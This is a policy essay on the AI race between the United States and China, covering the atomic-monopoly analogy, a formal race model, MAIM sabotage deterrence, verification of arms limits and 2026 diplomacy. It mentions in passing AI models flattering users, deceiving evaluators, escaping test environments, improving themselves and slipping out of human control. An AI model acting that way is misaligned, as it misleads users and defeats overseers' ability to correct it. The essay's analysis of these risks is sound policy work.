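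Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, shares Mitre's concern that leaders may act on mistaken beliefs. A government might trust a forecast of success that Fearon would call worthless. This is a good reason to worry about a race, but it doesn't show that the winner would benefit. Fearon is more convincing about a secure, well-run nuclear force. His critics have shown that a temporary advantage is possible, especially against a small arsenal, and that an overconfident leader might act on it.

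### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States held a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949. Its officials disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the bomb project's science, warned the secretary of war in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might take as long as twenty years. He was counting partly on a shortage of uranium, because the United States and Britain had bought up most of the high-grade ore they knew of.

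The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in late August 1949. Three weeks later, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most likely. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often credit the spies with saving a year or two. The Soviet Union also had excellent physicists, who knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work. It got uranium from Germany and Czechoslovakia, so controlling the known supply of ore did not stop the program.

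The atomic monopoly gave the United States little power over the Soviet Union. Stalin tightened his control of Eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman answered the blockade with an airlift. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe while the United States was sending most of its soldiers home, though it is unclear whether Stalin wanted to attack.

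One reason was that the United States had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and 50 two years later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime.

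The history of the American nuclear monopoly weakens the case that a lead in AI could be decisive. For four years, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its lead in AI is a matter of months, private companies sell much of the technology to the public, and China has hundreds of nuclear warheads.

The comparison with the American atomic monopoly doesn't settle whether a lead in AI could be decisive. AI can help to build its successor, which atomic bombs could not do. A company with enough chips can also start many copies of a model in a day, whereas the United States needed years to produce a large arsenal. Truman was reluctant to use the monopoly to make threats, but another leader might not be. If the Soviet Union had needed twenty years to build a bomb, as Groves predicted, the United States would have had more than 2,000 warheads by 1955 and the Soviet Union none,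 and the monopoly might well have been decisive.

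## Racing, sabotage and negotiated limits

A government can act as if a lead in AI would be decisive without knowing whether it would be. If its leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, they have reason to accept dangers they would normally refuse. They may field models that nobody has tested properly, or attack a rival's data centres in peacetime. The Pentagon took a step in this direction in its January memorandum, which ranked delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. A rival that sees such behaviour will probably assume that a lead would be decisive and hurry too, so two countries could run all the risks of a decisive race even if neither could gain a decisive lead.

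Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, therefore advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI while its rival feels insecure. He admits that governments have little influence on this discussion compared with companies trying to attract investment. By his standard, the CIA director's talk of "digital nuclear weapons" was unwise even if it fairly described what the models can do to computer networks.

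### Fast progress or long uncertainty

Two other contributors to the volume disagree about what makes the race dangerous. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks the danger is speed, because fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and the consequences get worse as models improve. In 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes kept a finished model for many months before release, but by 2025 they were describing outside tests that lasted days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. But he argues that if they explained all of it, companies would fix more known faults before release, and OpenAI would not have had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its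 users.

He expects several kinds of crisis. Terrorists might use AI in a biological or cyber attack, or a company might lose control of a model. A state might strike early because it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Automated systems on both sides could also start a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene.

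Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She starts from the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself and frightens its neighbours into arming too. Uncertainty adds to the fear because each side assumes the worst about what it can't see. The United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, while they were guessing at each other's capabilities and limits. AI is harder to observe than missiles, so Kreps would rather get through the uncertain period quickly, with enough openness about test results and computing power for governments to follow one another's progress. She also thinks AGI could calm crises by showing leaders how a rival is likely to interpret a blockade or sanctions.

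Much of their disagreement comes from their forecasts. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so going faster could shorten the period of uncertainty by many years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, going faster would save little time and mostly add accidents. Progress since they wrote in September 2025 has been closer to Brundage's forecast.

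Kreps's argument also depends on speed and openness going together, and in 2026 they mostly didn't. The US government, for example, kept its framework for reviewing new models secret. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could put itself at a disadvantage.

The evidence that competition makes companies cut corners is mixed. The set-up mistake that let Claude models into real companies' systems is the kind of accident Brundage had in mind, though a company under no pressure could have made the same mistake. But Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for extra safety tests, and Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, even though both companies were behind the leaders and had strong reason to hurry.

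### A model of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the incentive to neglect safety in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

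A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing to another team is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected score. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better whenever s is greater than Δ / e, so the most safety the leader can afford is

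s = Δ / e,

or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Disaster if e = 1 | Disaster if e = 0.5 | Disaster if e = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody can measure e or Δ for real countries. But the formula shows why a government's beliefs about losing matter. A government that expects a rival's victory to end in conquest behaves as if e were close to 1, even if it would really lose only some trade and prestige.

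More teams also make the race more dangerous. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ / (n × e). When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can add to the danger. With the same settings, two teams that know each other's skill face an average 67 per cent chance of disaster instead of 50. Teams that find out they are nearly level cut safety to almost nothing. This poses a problem for Kreps's remedy, although she is concerned with wars that start from misjudgment, which the model does not include.

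The model also leaves out a good deal. It assumes that the lead is decisive, so one team wins everything and the race ends. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, though a more reliable AI system may sell better and be easier for soldiers to use. The teams can't steal from or sabotage each other, or sign an agreement. Taken as a rough guide, the model gives governments two ways to make the leader more careful, by increasing its lead or by making defeat less frightening. Export controls may increase the lead but also make defeat more frightening. If they doubled both Δ and e, the leader would be no more careful than before.

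### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States can also try to stop a rival instead of outrunning it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would wait for a rival to gain either of two advantages from superintelligence. "Subnuclear dominance" would let the rival overpower others without affecting their nuclear deterrents, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrents too. The idea of preventive attack has precedents. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it did not attack, and China acquired nuclear weapons.

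Hendrycks and his co-authors call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It is supposed to work like this:

1. A state learns that a rival is making a bid for dominance through AI.
2. It threatens to disrupt the project. It might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and could go as far as physical attacks on data centres.
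3. The rival expects to lose its investment, so it holds back or negotiates.
4. Both sides let each other see enough of their data centres that neither has to attack on suspicion.

They think the first three steps already describe the world. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to particular acts, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

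A state that wants to make this threat must know where the rival's chips are, which is fairly easy for the largest data centres, and what the chips are doing, which takes spies or hackers. It must also recognise when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose acting against an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without people.

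A foreign intelligence service may struggle to tell when AI has gone from doing most AI research to doing all of it. AI already does a growing share of that research, yet METR saw no clear acceleration in the public record. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years, according to most forecasts.

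### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a more basic problem. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, and a state that ignores the threat and suffers an attack loses its AI project too. It might as well carry on and hope. Suppose success is worth V, sabotage succeeds with probability p, and an attack costs the victim an extra C in damage. A state that stops gets nothing, so it should continue if

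(1 − p)V > pC.

If success is worth ten times the extra damage from sabotage, a state should stop its project only if the rival has at least a 91 per cent chance of wrecking it. Covert sabotage is unlikely to be that reliable. Threatening something much worse than sabotage would lower the threshold, but would also make war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that won't stop. Having to spend money and time protecting its data centres slows that state down, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its aims. They also reject comparisons with nuclear deterrence because, they say, MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, so it doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the attacker.

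This is hard to reconcile with another part of their argument. They want early, limited sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line, but the warning only works if the rival knows who sent it and why. A company whose training run fails might blame its own software.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they say that many objections to MAIM are really objections to racing for superintelligence. States would have reasons to sabotage each other, and might act on bad intelligence, even if the practice had no name. But Hendrycks and Khoja go too far when they describe pursuing dominance through AI as a possible act of war, because outsiders can't easily tell a company training its next commercial model from a state seeking dominance.

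Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had criticised MAIM before that reply appeared, and later put numbers on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the case in which China tries to stop the United States and divides it into three claims:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. He gives this about 70 per cent. Chinese analysts will watch American progress closely, but many influential people in China doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence.
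- If so, China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months. He gives this about 60 per cent. China would want to protect its sovereignty, but it would also fear retaliation and might expect to catch up without a fight.
- If it attacks, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60 per cent too. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, but hawks might treat any concession as weakness.

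Multiplying these estimates together gives about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's judgment, and the 60 per cent for an attack looks high. Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models, so Beijing would be damaging something its own industry uses. Mueller similarly argues that if China is content to follow closely, it would find sabotage counterproductive and espionage much more useful.

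Delaney also shows that MAIM conflicts with ordinary security advice. Someone who wants the threat to work should not want American companies to reach security level 5, because rivals could then neither watch their projects nor disrupt them with cyberattacks, and might turn to missiles. But weaker security also makes theft easier for criminal gangs as well as governments. Brundage would choose strong security. He thinks America and China might each prefer the other to guard its models well, just as each prefers the other to have secure control of its nuclear weapons.

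### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Mueller asks how a country could persuade a rival not to attack its AI industry. It can guard its data centres, hide them, or spread the work over so many sites that no single attack would do much damage. These defences are expensive up front and slow research, and an attacker can look for whatever they leave exposed. Mueller notes that the same reasoning can lead a country to strike first at the forces that threaten it, which could start the war it wanted to avoid.

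The United States can threaten to retaliate. It already pays for armed forces that could punish a large attack, so this may be cheaper. The threat is credible against a missile strike, which nobody could launch anonymously. It is much less credible against a covert cyberattack, because the attacker may hope to escape blame and would not expect a nuclear response anyway.

A state can also make peace more attractive to a rival through shared research, openness about its plans, or benefits that continue only while the rival behaves. Mueller cites the warning example of Japan, which attacked in 1941 because its leaders thought their position would only get worse. He considers this approach ambitious for Washington and Beijing but doesn't assume their hostility will last forever.

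A country can't fully pursue all of these approaches at once, since protecting a data centre removes the vulnerability that might have reassured a rival. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one approach without harming the others. His clearest example is better tracing of cyberattacks, which would make retaliation more credible and reduce the risk of blaming the wrong country. RAND's players feared making that mistake in the exercise about a rogue AI.

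### Why ordinary arms control fails

Arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI falls into a "dead zone" for treaties. A technology falls into this zone if its military and civilian versions look alike and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can tell a warship from a cargo ship without going aboard. They can't distinguish military from civilian nuclear technology that easily, but they can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the host's tanks or aircraft. To check what an AI model is for, they might need to see its code, its training data and how the army uses it. A state that allowed this would reveal its weaknesses to its rival, so it would rather compete than agree to limits.

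Vaynman and Volpe conclude that governments should keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI and stop trying to limit AI itself. Their example is long-range rockets. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union based their missiles and space launchers in much the same way. They later put the missiles in hardened silos so that the missiles could survive an attack, while the launchers stayed above ground. Satellites could then tell the two apart, although nobody had planned this for arms control.

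A group of leading states and companies, which Vaynman and Volpe call a cartel, could create such differences on purpose. Members might put a cryptographic mark in every military system, run these systems on separate hardware, or require them to show how they reached a decision. They would share military AI only with countries that accepted the same rules, much as nuclear exporters do with reactors.

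Companies might join for commercial reasons. Some buyers pay more for certified goods, such as sustainably grown timber. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also do things that companies can't, such as run the customs checks that support the scheme against conflict diamonds. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a government can put heavy pressure on a supplier.

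The proposal would be hard to carry out. The Pentagon puts Gemini and ChatGPT on its own networks, and PLA units ask for tools built on DeepSeek, because commercial models are good and cheap. A cartel would have to persuade both armed forces to give up some of the convenience of using them. Inspectors could identify a military system by its mark, but they couldn't rule one out if the mark was missing, because somebody might have removed it.

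Vaynman and Volpe also admit that members would cheat if a secret lead could last long or bring a large advantage. Their cartel can therefore work only if winning the race wouldn't be decisive. A government that believes it would be decisive would have good reason to pretend to join instead of actually joining.

### What a rival could check today

Brundage is more hopeful about limits on the most powerful models, because training them takes large numbers of chips in data centres that are hard to hide. But locating the chips does not show who controls them or what they compute, and he thinks outside observation alone will not distinguish civilian from military use.

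One way around this is to account for computing time. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so if a state showed inspectors how it had used most of its chips, they would worry only about the rest, which could still be a large number. If a country declared 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 and explained what 95 per cent of them had done, the other 5,000 could repeat DeepSeek V3's training run in about 23 days, though they would need far longer to train a frontier model of late 2026.

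| Promise | How a rival could check it | Prospects today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declare all large data centres | Satellites, construction and electricity use | Good for the largest sites |
| Stay below a number of chips | Sales records and inspections | Partial, because buyers smuggle and rent chips |
| Train no model above a certain size | Records of computing time, or chips that report their own use | Poor without close access |
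| Keep people in charge of AI research | Evaluators working inside the companies | Poor, since no such access exists between rivals |
| Keep people in military decisions | Inspection of command systems | Very poor, because it would expose secrets |

Chips that could securely report on their own work would do the most to strengthen negotiated limits. Hendrycks and Khoja see promise in early results on checking chips' locations and using AI to help inspect data centres. Brundage points out that past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation, so it would be a mistake to wait for a crisis before starting.

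### The calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei went further and argued in an essay that developers must improve their models more slowly, according to MeriTalk. Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed him. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 23 September to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place, and wanted President Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate an international pause.

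The heads of three competing companies asked for a slowdown, which is unusual. They had some commercial interest in one, since a general slowdown would tend to protect the companies already in front. But the race model would also predict their request, because no company can safely slow down alone if it thinks the others will overtake it.

The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, responded to the Sanders bill the same day, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reports. He wanted to maintain American dominance and said the country's technology companies would stay ahead. President Trump had already argued that China would benefit from American restrictions.

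"Disarmament" is a poor word for Amodei's proposal, because a country that slows the improvement of its models keeps the ones it has. "Unilateral" is the more serious charge, and Amodei had tried to deal with it. He also asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). If a lack of chips slowed China too, America could be careful without losing its lead.

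But China found the plan unacceptable because of the same part that made it feasible for America. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called the executives' appeals "self-serving" and a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The foreign ministry accused the executives of fearmongering. Anyone in Beijing who already believed that Washington wanted to contain China could easily have read the plan as proof.

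### Which limits interest China

Chinese officials share some of the worries. On 14 September a Chinese standards body published a new AI safety framework that warns of models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and escaping test environments. It asks developers to check safety during training but is only guidance, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Amodei, by contrast, wants independent evaluators to have continuing access inside companies. Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers a service to the public.

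China's minister of state security listed six main risks of AI that same weekend, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). One was a threat to the security of the political regime, a risk Washington is unlikely to want to help reduce. In December Chinese advisers again rejected a slowdown but favoured incident reporting and limits on systems that rewrite themselves, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). Chinese interest in limits is therefore real, but so far it covers only particular dangers and human control, not a mutual slowdown.

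### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the Washington meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. In Washington, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*.

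They set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and share good ways of testing models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. By early December it was still unclear where the dialogue stood.

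US and Chinese military officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two countries made limited use of it after restoring it. If an AI incident occurred during a Taiwan crisis, they would need a working line, but one of them might cut it off.

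After Shenzhen, Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the control of nuclear weapons. But Bessent's wording leaves open which operations count as major and how much a person has to do, so someone who approves a list of 300 targets in ten minutes would count as involved. Neither country can check the other's command systems, so the promise will depend mostly on each side's own interest in keeping control of its forces.

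Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition between the two countries. Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued through the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The United States had tightened its rules on remote access three days before the meeting. The meetings gave the two countries ways to discuss accidents but did not limit how fast or how far either develops AI.

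### The case against calling it a race

Some scholars think the idea of a race itself causes much of the harm. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI does not fit the usual meaning of an arms race, in which rivals push each other into unusually fast increases in military spending. AI was a very small part of defence budgets, and it is a general-purpose technology that armies use in many ways rather than a weapon they stockpile. The PLA's published AI contracts, worth about half a billion dollars over two years, fit his description.

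Scharre still sees two dangers. Armed forces might skip tests because they think their rivals are skipping them, and each side might automate more of its decisions to keep up with the other until people could no longer control the fighting. Both could happen without a surge in spending, so a government that looked only for an arms race could miss them.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), finding little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. He thinks American companies have used the story of a race to argue against regulation. He and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of a race could be harmful even if no race existed, because it makes caution and cooperation look like weakness. If he is right about China, the United States is taking the risks of a race that China hasn't entered, and may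 eventually persuade China to join. Beijing's emphasis on wide use of AI and its tolerance of open releases support his view.

The usual reply is that China's abilities matter more than its intentions, because its companies are only months behind and Beijing could decide to race later. On this view, American restraint would hand China the lead. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

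How quickly that happened would depend on what Chinese companies did in the meantime. If the leader has a lead of L months and works at a fraction r of its normal speed, while the follower works at a fraction f of its own, the lead lasts for

t = L / (f − r) months.

A six-month lead would last a year if American companies worked at half speed and Chinese companies at full speed. The lead would last two years if Chinese companies also slowed, to three-quarters speed, because they had fewer new American models to learn from. A long slowdown by one side would therefore lose the lead, as the reply says, but a short one would use up only part of it. A short slowdown would also do little harm to most of the armed forces, which take years to absorb a new model and could use the time to adopt the models they already have.

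Cyber operations are the exception, since hackers and defenders can use a better model almost immediately. If a slowdown let Chinese models catch up in this area, the United States could notice the harm within months.

The United States and China might more easily accept a narrower agreement not to let AI systems design their successors without people in control, which American executives and the Chinese standards body have both identified as a danger. This would leave companies free to improve their models in other ways, and neither government wants the other to lose control of its AI. At present, though, neither could verify that the other was complying.
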